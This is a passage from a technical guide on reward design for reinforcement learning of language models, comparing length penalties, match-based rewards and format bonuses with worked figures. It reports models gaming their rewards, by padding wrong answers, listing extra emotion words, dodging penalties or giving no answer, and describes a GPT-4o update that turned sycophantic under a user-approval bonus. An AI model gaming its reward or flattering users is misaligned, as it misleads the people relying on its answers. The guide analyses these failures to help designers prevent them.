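where r_start is the value at zero length, r_end the value at the maximum length Lmax, and each has separate settings for correct and wrong answers. In the main experiments correct answers went from 2 down to 1, wrong answers went from −10 up to 0, and any answer that hit the limit of 14,336 tokens received −10.

| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
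|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward made length and accuracy much more stable during training and improved benchmark results. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

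The table shows why. A model that cannot solve a problem gains about 7 points of reward by stretching a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens. More generally, suppose that extra length does not affect accuracy and that the model answers a given question correctly with probability p. Its expected reward is then p + w(11p − 10), where w falls from 1 to 0 as the answer grows. When p is below 10/11, or about 91%, the second term is negative, so the model gains by padding. The gain is largest where p is smallest, which agrees with what Yeo and colleagues observed: low training accuracy increased both the pressure towards length and the repetition.

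Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty. The algorithm scans the answer for any sequence of 40 tokens that has already appeared and applies a penalty of 0.05 to each token in the repeat. The penalised model wrote shorter answers and scored better on benchmarks. The penalty worked best when it fell on the repeated tokens themselves, so they gave it its own discount factor, slightly below 1, which stops it from spreading back over everything the model wrote earlier. Lowering this factor from 1 to 0.999 raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 55.7% to 58.0%.

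Discounting the correctness reward hurt accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both terms, accuracy was 47.9%, down from 50.4% before reinforcement learning. Discounting gave much credit only to tokens close to the final answer, and the model learned to quickly abandon any approach that did not lead straight to the answer.

Developers cannot apply this fix directly in standard GRPO, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The penalty also catches only exact repeats, so a model that rephrases the same step each time would escape it.

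Yeo and colleagues also tried giving wrong answers no reward and correct answers a reward that rose with length from 0 to 10. Answers became dramatically longer, and performance on some benchmarks fell because the model often failed to finish within the context window. A bonus that keeps growing with length can therefore misfire even when only correct answers earn it.

### Counting matches

Many tasks have no single correct string, so developers reward partial matches with a reference. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, without limiting it to a fixed list of words. The reward was the task's official metric, which groups words by meaning and compares the groups with human labels. Because the metric ignored synonyms, extra words for the same emotion didn't lower the score, and each different emotion gave the model another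 chance of a match. The model learned to list many emotion words.

Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model names more emotions than the human labels contain. With m human labels and n > m predicted words, the three versions they tried were 1/(n − m + 1), m/n and log m / log n. For three labels and six predictions, these come to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61.

All three penalties stopped the long lists. The strictest also led to what the paper calls reward degradation, so the paper recommends the other two. Scores on the metric were 67.6, 67.8 and 68.1 with the penalties and 68.4 without. The model trained without a penalty scored highest, even though it had exploited the reward, because the test used the same flawed metric. Since log 1 = 0, the third formula gives no reward to any answer longer than one word when a video has only one human label, so the penalty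 that is otherwise the loosest becomes the harshest.

Search agents, models that look up documents before they answer, often train with token F1 as the reward. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines it as 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Exact match, the stricter alternative, gives 1 for an identical answer and 0 for anything else. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" gets an F1 of 0.67 and an exact-match score of 0. Partial credit is reasonable there, but F1 also gives 0.5 to the wrong answer "Louis Armstrong" when the reference is "Neil Armstrong".

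Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared F1 and exact match as rewards for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO. The larger model averaged an exact-match score of 0.391 when trained on F1 and 0.422 when trained on exact match. Training on F1 also led to a lower F1 score. It did worse because the model increasingly gave no answer, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed roughly stable.

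They blame the collapse on giving zero to both missing and wrong answers. That cannot be the full explanation, because exact match also gives both zero and did not cause the collapse. But they did fix the problem by subtracting 0.1 when the model did not search and another 0.1 when it did not answer, and the F1-trained model then reached 0.429.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the opposite ranking. They used GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds per reward. After at most 180 steps, exact match had the lowest score for every seed, averaging 0.271 against 0.305 for plain F1. None of their F1 runs collapsed, although those runs had no protection against missing answers.

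Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that a small model rarely gives an exact match. Early in training, about 5% of its answers were exact. If that rate applied to every question, 77% of groups of five answers would contain no exact match, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. F1 still gives the answers in such a group different scores. The models trained on exact match also failed to finish more often. On questions that needed several searches, 22.8% of their attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the models trained on F1.

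This evidence is limited because Jayadas and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they used to report results. In the one run they continued to 310 steps, exact match recovered to 0.318, which suggests that exact match may only be slower. The two experiments also differ in model, algorithm, prompt and training data, so no single difference can be identified as the cause. Jayadas and colleagues cite a third comparison, at 7 billion parameters, in which F1 also did better, but they do not establish what triggers the collapse. For now, a developer who trains on F1 should monitor the share of questions that the model answers at all.

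F1 can still be a poor reward for searching after the collapse is prevented. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's first-hand account of training a search agent, describes a run in which fixes for the collapse stabilized training. The agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, and when it did search, it often ignored what it found. Its F1 score rose because it guessed better. The reward measured only overlap with the right answer, but the developer also wanted answers based on retrieved documents.

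### Format rewards

A format reward is meant only to get the model to put its answer where software can find it. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives −1 for a malformed answer and the F1 score for a well-formed one. Another common design gives a small positive reward to a well-formed answer even when it is wrong.

Jayadas and colleagues tested the second design. In one version of their reward, a well-formed answer with no overlap with the reference received 0.1 instead of 0. At the start of training, models trained with the three rewards gave exact answers equally often, but the average reward was 0.113 with the format floor, 0.072 with plain F1 and 0.045 with exact match. In the longest runs, the version with the floor reached the highest training reward and the lowest rate of exact answers. Its reward was higher partly because well-formed wrong answers earned credit, so a developer who compared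 the training curves would have chosen the model that gave exact answers least often.

The floor improved format. For one seed, it raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact matches rose by only 0.9 percentage points. For another seed, exact matches were lower with the floor than without it. A format reward helps most when the model does not yet know the format. Lian and colleagues had already taught their model the format by supervised fine-tuning, and training it on the format reward alone made it slightly worse at the task. Training on the format and accuracy rewards together gave a better result than training on the accuracy reward alone.

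Models can also produce more and more formatting tags that earn no bonus. Xu and colleagues prompted their agent to put its reasoning between designated tags but rewarded only exact matches. In one run, the number of these tags surged as performance collapsed. Over the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with reward at 0.43, compared with roughly zero in a stable run. They suggest that training reinforced the tags because they happened to coincide with reward, even though they didn't cause it. Ten steps is a short window, so this explanation is a conjecture. A prompt that did not ask for explicit reasoning avoided the problem and raised average accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422.

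### User approval

A bonus for user approval is tempting because the signal seems to come directly from the people the model serves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that training for the update included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

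The ratings were real feedback from users, but a user rates an answer on reading it, usually before finding out whether the advice was sound. Agreeing with the user raises the rating immediately and takes no skill. The case also shows how a bonus that seems reasonable on its own can do harm by weakening the effect of another reward term.

This failure can occur without a separate approval signal, because reward models are trained on human preferences and can learn the same tendency. Fein and colleagues still found sycophancy in current reward models, and the subtraction that worked for length did not reliably remove it. They suggest that sycophancy has no single direction in the model's activations because it depends on context and overlaps with real signs of quality. A simple correction term is therefore unlikely to fix an approval bonus.

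### Finding the cheapest behaviour

Before adding a bonus, a designer can identify which behaviour that increases it would be easiest for the model to learn, and decide whether they want that behaviour. It is usually something the model can do on every prompt without solving the task, such as repeating a paragraph, listing every emotion or agreeing with the user. If the designer does not want the behaviour, the bonus needs a cap, a condition or a different measurement before training starts.

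The designer can test the reward function by running it on an honest attempt and a few deliberately bad answers, such as an empty one, a padded one and a confident guess. This takes a few minutes, and with the cosine reward it would have shown a long wrong answer scoring 7 points above a short one.

Each fix is a new reward term, so it needs the same test. For instance, a model can most easily avoid the penalty for not searching by making a single query and ignoring the results. Xu and colleagues found that their penalty helped in practice, but it treats such a query the same as a useful search.

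The test does not predict every failure. Xu and colleagues found that their model learned to give no answer. A designer looking for ways to raise the reward would not have thought of this, because giving no answer earns nothing under F1.

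## Choosing the form of a length penalty

The easiest way for a model to avoid a length penalty is to stop early, whether or not its answer is right. The main forms of penalty differ in how much they reward stopping early. One useful test uses four rollouts for the same prompt: correct answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and wrong answers of 500 and 6,000 tokens. With the penalty applied, the shorter correct answer should score higher than the longer one, and both should score higher than the 500-token wrong answer.

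### A charge on every token

The plainest form subtracts a fixed charge per token from every rollout:

R = c − βL

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in tokens and β is the charge. It assumes that every token is equally wasteful, although, as *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out, long answers often contain valid steps that the model needs. That objection applies to every penalty on total length.

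This form also ranks short wrong answers above long correct ones if the penalty is large enough. With β = 0.0001, the four rollouts receive 0.90, 0.60, −0.05 and −0.60, so both correct answers still score highest. With β = 0.0003, they receive 0.70, −0.20, −0.15 and −1.80, so the 500-token wrong answer scores higher than the 4,000-token correct one. The order flips once the penalty for the 3,500 extra tokens exceeds 1.

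A designer can prevent the flip by keeping β below 1 divided by the maximum length. This does not help on prompts the model never solves. Every rollout there has c = 0, so the rewards differ only by length, and the update favours the shortest wrong answer.

### A penalty only near the length limit

Every training run has a maximum answer length, at which the software cuts the model off. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and university partners, applies a penalty only as an answer approaches this limit. For a limit Lmax and a window of W tokens below it, the penalty is

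- 0 if L ≤ Lmax − W
- (Lmax − W − L) / W if Lmax − W < L ≤ Lmax
- −1 if L > Lmax

The team added the length penalty to a correctness reward of +1 or −1. The limit was 20,480 tokens and the penalty applied over the last 4,096, so it started at 16,384 tokens.

ByteDance wanted a cleaner training signal. By default, a truncated answer gets a bad reward, which can punish sound reasoning for being too long. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty then raised it to 41%. The team added its changes one after another, so the soft penalty's three-point gain might have been different in another order.

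This form treats any length below the window as acceptable, so it will probably do nothing about waste. A model can recheck simple sums for 16,000 tokens without being penalized. *FLOORA* (2026), which used the same penalty to train a model for architectural floor plans, states that the penalty does not encourage shorter answers. *ReSPO* (2026) used a wide window of 4,096 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so its penalty starts halfway to the limit and can affect quite ordinary answers.

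Developers who borrow the formula also need to check the scale of their correctness reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty must be halved to keep DAPO's balance. The full penalty would give a correct answer at the length limit a total reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer, while the halved penalty would give it 0.5.

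*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) uses a similar shape for reasoning about video. Its length reward stays at the maximum up to a target length, then declines linearly. The reward is flat below the target because rewarding extra brevity would lead the model to cut too much.

### Scaling between the shortest and longest rollout

A fixed limit treats easy and hard prompts alike. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a training report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead measures each answer against the others in its group:

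λ = 0.5 − (L − Lshort) / (Llong − Lshort)

where Lshort and Llong are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts. The shortest gets 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0. Moonshot multiplied this term by a weight and added it to a correctness reward of 0 or 1.

In the example, the length terms are +0.41, −0.14, 0 and −0.50. With a weight of 1, the totals are 1.41, 0.86, 0 and −0.50. A wrong answer scores at most 0, and a correct one scores at least 1 minus half the weight, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one unless the weight exceeds 2.

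This form treats the spread of lengths in a group as a measure of how much text the prompt needs. But if all the rollouts have between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the shortest still gets 0.5 and the longest −0.5, so a ten-token difference has the same effect as a difference of several thousand tokens in another group. Wrong answers also affect the length term for correct ones. If the 6,000-token failure had run to 12,000 tokens, the term for the 4,000-token correct answer would have risen from −0.14 to +0.20.

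Moonshot introduced its length penalty because answers grew much longer during training, which raised costs. It found that the penalty could slow early learning, so it first trained without the penalty and then applied it at a constant strength. In their early 2025 reports, neither ByteDance nor Moonshot reported using a simple per-token penalty, though either may have changed its practice since.

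### Penalising only correct answers

Penalizing length only in correct answers stops rewarding wrong answers for being short. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the linear version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. But a correct answer still scores below a wrong one when γL exceeds 1. With γ = 0.0003, the 4,000-token correct answer earns −0.20, while both wrong answers earn 0. It therefore ranks below even the 6,000-token wrong answer, which ranked last when the penalty applied to every answer.

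Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, added a bound. Their reward is

R = c × [1 − α σ((L − m) / s)]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1, so a correct answer always earns more than 1 − α and a wrong one earns 0. In the example, m is 2,500 and s is 1,500. With α = 0.2, the two correct answers earn 0.95 and 0.85.

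They tested this on two reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, using about 3,200 mathematics problems and only 100 reinforcement learning steps. The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results compared with the same model before training:

| Benchmark | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | About −50% | Similar |
| MATH (harder problems) | −30% | About −1 point |
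| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | −16% | Slight gain |

The savings are largest on the easiest problems, as a developer would hope. The penalty does not explain all of the savings, because answers to MATH and AIME problems also became shorter when Arora and Zanette trained with no penalty (α = 0). They suspect this happened because the models had no earlier reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. Compared with that run, training with α = 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. The method also did better than fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers, which performed worse than cutting off the original model's answers early.

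Arora and Zanette also prove that the penalty preserves accuracy, under strong assumptions:

- For each prompt, the model can represent any probability distribution over a finite set of possible answers, independently of its behaviour on other prompts.
- The set contains at least one correct answer to every prompt.
- Training finds the best possible model for the whole distribution of prompts, with no error from limited samples.

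The proof then follows almost directly from the bound. A correct answer always gets a positive reward and a wrong one gets zero, so the model that maximizes reward has 100% accuracy with or without the penalty. Arora and Zanette call the setup highly simplified. A real 7-billion-parameter model cannot solve every problem, and the guarantee does not limit how much accuracy such a model may lose during training.

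*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) gives a correct answer a reward of 1 plus a bonus for brevity, instead of 1 minus a penalty for length. The paper warns that if the penalty's coefficient is too large, subtracting it can push a long correct answer's reward towards zero. Group-based training responds only to differences within a group, so switching to a bonus leaves the preference among correct answers about the same but widens the gap between correct and wrong answers.

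### Target lengths

Someone who has to pay for a model's computing or wait for its answers may want to set the length directly. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow an instruction to think for n tokens, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

R = c − α |n − L|, with α = 0.0003

This form requires the prompt writer to know how long the answer should be. If the target is too high, the penalty rewards extra length. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the 1,000-token correct answer earns only 0.10, while the 4,000-token one earns 1. If the target is too low, a short wrong answer can score higher than a long correct one. With a target of 500, the 4,000-token correct answer earns −0.05 and the 500-token wrong answer earns 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the correct one misses the target by at least 3,334 tokens more than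 the wrong one does.

The method nevertheless controlled length well on mathematics benchmarks, where average lengths came within about 3% of the target. On other subjects, the error was between 20% and 40%. Accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the same base model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length instruction.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version to treat n as a maximum. Its reward is c × clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1), where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly on budget earns 0.5, a shorter correct answer earns more, and a wrong answer earns 0. This model matched the accuracy of the one trained without length instructions and often used up to half as many tokens as the exact-target version. The reward's weakness is that correct answers far over budget also earn 0, which happens 1,667 tokens past the target if α is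 again 0.0003.

*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) also puts a budget in the prompt and multiplies the accuracy reward by a factor that falls as the response goes further over budget. The designer has to decide which tokens count towards the budget. When the penalty covered only the reasoning, the model quickly learned to close its reasoning block early to avoid it, so the final reward counts the whole response.

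A length target is even more fragile without a correctness reward. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was −|20 − length|, so it did not depend on the summary's content. Almost immediately, the model began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every completion in a group then had the same length, so all the advantages were zero and the reward no longer affected training. Only the small KL penalty still had an effect, and the model drifted back towards its starting point without learning to write short summaries.

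The title calls this reward hacking, but the model earned very low rewards, so it was closer to a failed search. It is unclear from a single run why the answers grew. The example does show that a reward can have a clear target and still give the model no direction when all the rollouts miss it by the same amount.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Most of these rewards add a length term to a task reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that adding is itself the problem. In a reward of the form R + λS, where S rises as the answer gets shorter, a model can make up for a worse answer by writing less. It can also raise its reward through brevity alone on a prompt where every answer is equally bad. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies instead:

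R′ = R × 1 / (1 + α L / M)

where R is the task reward and M is the mean length of the group. If R is zero, shortening the answer gains nothing. If R is high, length matters more. In the example M is 2,875, and with α = 0.33 the correct answers earn 0.90 and 0.69 while both wrong ones earn 0.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, unconditional additive penalties quickly shortened answers and severely reduced performance at every value of λ they tried. They also report that training with Moonshot's form collapsed, and they attribute the collapse to the lack of a condition on correctness. That explanation is incomplete, because Moonshot's form penalises longer wrong answers but gives short ones no bonus. Li and colleagues also used the standard GRPO advantage, which divides by the standard deviation, whereas Moonshot's algorithm only subtracts the mean.

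The objection does not apply to penalties on correct answers only. Li and colleagues show that, when the task reward is 0 or 1, a multiplicative penalty is mathematically the same as subtracting a penalty from correct answers only. Any advantage GR3 has over Arora and Zanette's reward in mathematics must therefore come from something other than multiplication.

Length penalties differ in how they scale length. Arora and Zanette divide by the standard deviation of the answer lengths, which becomes very small when a model's answers to an easy prompt are all nearly the same length. If the only two correct answers have 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, their formula gives them the same rewards as it would give answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. GR3 divides by the mean length, so it gives the 1,000- and 1,010-token answers almost equal rewards.

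Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both rewards for 800 steps. With Arora and Zanette's reward at α = 0.2, it scored 60.5% on MATH-500, compared with 88.7% for GR3. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one line of faulty working and answered −2i. (The right answer is −2 + 7i.)

This was not a fair test of the original method, which ran for 100 steps. Arora and Zanette also did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, because dividing sharply reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues apparently did divide, and a coefficient of 0.01 shortened answers almost as much as 0.2 did, which suggests that the division overrode the coefficient.

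GR3 still needs a coefficient of its own. Li and colleagues varied it with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| α | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
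| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |

With the length-penalty coefficient α set to 1, the model missed most of the gains training could have produced. Below 0.33, answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues had chosen 0.33 as the largest coefficient for which a correct answer of average length would almost never receive a negative advantage. This condition cannot be met when every answer in a group is correct and their lengths differ, so they discarded such groups.

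Surprisingly, most of the penalised models beat the unpenalised one. Li and colleagues suggest that long answers spread the reward over many tokens that contribute little. Truncation could also have hurt the unpenalised model, because training capped answers at 16,384 tokens and a model that averages 13,000 on competition problems would often have hit that cap. In code generation with the 7-billion-parameter model, however, GR3 scored slightly lower than plain GRPO on the LiveCodeBench benchmark (41.6% against 42.4%), though it used about 30% fewer tokens.

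Multiplication is most useful when the task reward is a continuous score from a reward model, because penalizing only correct answers would then require an arbitrary threshold for correctness. Every threshold Li and colleagues tried gave lower rewards than plain GRPO and made answers too short. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, GR3 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. Plain GRPO reached 90.6 but doubled the length. The coefficient for chat was 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics, so a developer cannot reuse a coefficient chosen for one kind of reward with another.

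A multiplicative penalty also requires task rewards that are never negative. With DAPO's reward of −1 for wrong answers, the same formula would give −0.95 to the 500-token failure and −0.59 to the 6,000-token one, so the model would learn to write longer wrong answers.

The factor should also stay above zero, because otherwise a correct answer that is too long gets the same reward as a wrong one. If every correct answer to a hard prompt is too long, the model then has no incentive to solve it. *HMPO* (2026) gives no reward to a correct answer that exceeds its length budget, and presents this as a more direct signal than an additive reward. It adapts the budget during training, which may make such cases less common.

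### The four rollouts compared

A length penalty can rank individual answers correctly and still lead a model to trade accuracy for brevity on average. Suppose a model can answer the prompt carefully in 4,000 tokens and always be right, or quickly in 1,000 tokens and sometimes be wrong. The last column shows how often the quick method must be right to earn a higher average reward than the careful one, with the group's reference lengths held fixed. Before any length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

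| Form and setting | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 500 | Wrong, 6,000 | Quick method pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on all, β = 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.60 | 70% |
| Charge on all, β = 0.0003 | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −1.80 | 10% |
| DAPO's penalty, *ReSPO*'s limits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.23 | Never |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.50 | 61% |
| Correct-only linear, γ = 0.0003 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | Always pays |
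| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| L1 exact, target 500 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0 | −1.65 | 10% |
| L1 exact, target 4,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −1.05 | −0.60 | Never |
| L1 maximum, target 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 76% |

The 500-token wrong answer scores higher than the 4,000-token correct one in three rows: the higher penalty on all rollouts, the linear correct-only penalty, and L1 with a target of 500. In each case, the penalty cancels the whole reward for correctness. The two answers tie under L1's maximum-length reward. The remaining forms score every correct answer in this group above every wrong one.

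Even so, Arora and Zanette's reward would favour a quick method that is right 91% of the time over a careful one that is always right. GR3's reward would favour the quick method even if it were right only 77% of the time. These figures depend on the coefficient at least as much as on the form of the penalty, so they do not show which method is better. With α = 0.1, GR3's threshold rises to 91%, almost the same as Arora and Zanette's with a coefficient of 0.2.

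For tasks with a reliable checker, the most defensible starting point is a bounded penalty applied only to correct answers. Wrong answers then gain nothing by being short, and every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one. If the developer only wants to stop answers from running into the limit, DAPO's penalty interferes least. If users need to choose their own budgets, a maximum length is safer than an exact target because it does not reward padding. In each case, the designer can repeat this calculation on real rollouts from the starting model, including the longest correct answer and a group in which every answer is wrong.

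## Choosing the size of a length penalty

Even a well-designed length penalty lowers accuracy if its coefficient is too large, and has little effect if it is too small. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the coefficient and shows how much accuracy a given value would trade for brevity, but it can't give the best value, which depends on how much text the model needs for each problem. Developers usually look for that value with a sweep, training the same model several times with different coefficients and comparing the results.

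### The largest coefficient that rewards an attempt

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, derive a limit for the plain charge per token. Suppose a problem needs a solution of at least L tokens. With a coefficient of α, the correct solution earns 1 − αL. A model that gives up immediately writes almost nothing, so it earns about 0. Solving the problem pays only if

1 − αL > 0, which means α < 1/L

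A problem that needs 500 tokens allows any coefficient below 0.002. One that needs 10,000 tokens requires a coefficient below 0.0001. No single value suits both problems:

| Coefficient | 500-token solution | Same solution padded to 1,000 tokens | 10,000-token solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 | −9.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.00005 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

At 0.001, the penalty strongly discourages padding on the easy problem, but the model gets more reward by giving up on the hard one than by solving it. At 0.00005, solving the hard problem is worthwhile, but doubling the length of the easy answer lowers the reward by only 0.025. Feng and colleagues conclude that the coefficient has to vary with difficulty, and their method adjusts it automatically.

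The practical limit on α is often lower than 1/L, because the derivation assumes that the model always succeeds when it writes L tokens. If it succeeds with probability p and the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the average reward is p − αL and the limit falls to p/L. For a 10,000-token problem that the model solves one time in five, the limit is 0.00002. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the limit stays at 1/L. The limit also falls when the model can guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an immediate guess has an average reward of about 0.25, so α must be below 0.75/L even if the full solution always succeeds.

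Required lengths can vary widely within one training set. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, sampled answers from 15 models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on ten reasoning tasks. For each model and task, accuracy peaked at a particular length. When they made the tasks harder in controlled ways, the best length rose with the number of steps that had to be done in sequence (an average correlation of 0.80), but was only weakly related to the number of states the problem could be in (0.23). In a puzzle about people swapping objects, for example, the swaps are the steps, and the number of objects determines the number of states. A developer whose training set mixes two-step and twenty-step problems should therefore expect them to need very different length limits, even if they look alike.

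One way to avoid the limit is to fix the total penalty instead of the penalty per token. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared a fixed penalty for every reasoning step with a fixed total penalty spread evenly over the steps. The per-step penalty severely reduced accuracy on the AIME competition problems. The fixed total gave the same average accuracy as the paper's own method, 53.4%, but with longer answers. This fits the derivation, since a per-step penalty adds up to more on longer solutions.

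### How much accuracy a bounded penalty trades away

Arora and Zanette's bounded reward for a correct answer, 1 − α σ(z), stays within the limit for every α below 1. Here z is the answer's length in standard deviations above or below the mean. The reward can still favour a less accurate way of answering, and α determines how much less accurate.

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from their paper. Suppose a model can use a short method that is right 60% of the time, with answers one standard deviation below the mean length, or a long method that is right 90% of the time, with answers one standard deviation above it. Since σ(−1) is 0.269 and σ(1) is 0.731, and wrong answers earn 0, the average rewards are

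- short method: 0.6 × (1 − 0.269α)
- long method: 0.9 × (1 − 0.731α)

| α | Short method | Long method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.568 | 0.768 |
| 0.4 | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| 0.6 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| 0.8 | 0.471 | 0.374 |

The two methods earn equal reward at α ≈ 0.60. Above that, the short method earns more, even though it fails four times as often. A smaller coefficient allows a smaller loss of accuracy for the same reduction in length. At α = 0.2, a short method would have to be right about 81% of the time to beat the long one, so the designer is in effect accepting a loss of up to nine percentage points.

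The calculation holds the mean and standard deviation fixed, but training recomputes them from the current correct answers. When nearly all of those answers come from the long method, α must be above about 0.67 for training to favour the short one. That threshold falls to 0.50 when nearly all come from the short method. A shift towards short answers therefore makes the next shift easier, which could turn a gradual decline into a sudden one.

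The average reward can also fall during training. With α = 0.7, a model that always uses the long method gets an average reward of about 0.59. One that always uses the short method gets about 0.39, even though every update favours that method, because no answer gains from being shorter than average once every answer is short. A falling reward is therefore a reason to check accuracy before assuming that the optimiser is at fault.

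### Accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* is the most useful of the sweeps because it compares existing penalties rather than promoting a new one. It covers three open models with 1.5, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, four mathematics benchmarks and, for the smallest model, code generation. Each model trained for the same number of steps at every penalty strength, with answers capped at about 16,000 tokens.

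In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, where the best penalised version scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. For the smallest model, the pattern remained when every run had the same computing time, and when the evaluation doubled the maximum answer length, so neither undertraining nor truncation at test time seems to explain it.

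A moderate penalty can raise accuracy, but it does not always do so. On AIME 2025, the two Qwen3 models kept improving as their answers grew longer, with accuracy rising from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. On the other mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model also did at least as well without a penalty as with the best penalty.

To explain the decline at long lengths, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and grouped identical ones. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that differ from the most common answer. If 9 of 16 samples give the correct answer, the problem counts as correct for mode accuracy, although ordinary accuracy on it is 56% and leakage is 44%.

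As models were trained to write longer answers, mode accuracy kept rising even where ordinary accuracy had stopped, meaning that the most common answer was correct on more problems. Leakage also rose, meaning that individual samples differed from the most common answer more often. The choice of coefficient therefore depends on how a product uses samples. A product that samples once benefits from consistency, while one that takes a majority vote over many samples could do better with a weaker penalty.

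Short answers also have an advantage in majority voting, because a model can generate more of them with the same compute. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this voting with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. The original model stopped improving at 33.3% after 16 samples, while the version trained to be brief reached 50.0% with 512. The original had not gone through the same reinforcement learning, so the gain may not come from brevity. A developer who plans to use voting should test it on each model in the sweep.

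### Efficiency scores can favour a broken model

Bian and colleagues reward a correct answer with 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer the model has ever given to that problem. Longer correct answers earn a reduced reward, and wrong answers earn 0. They varied the reduced reward on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

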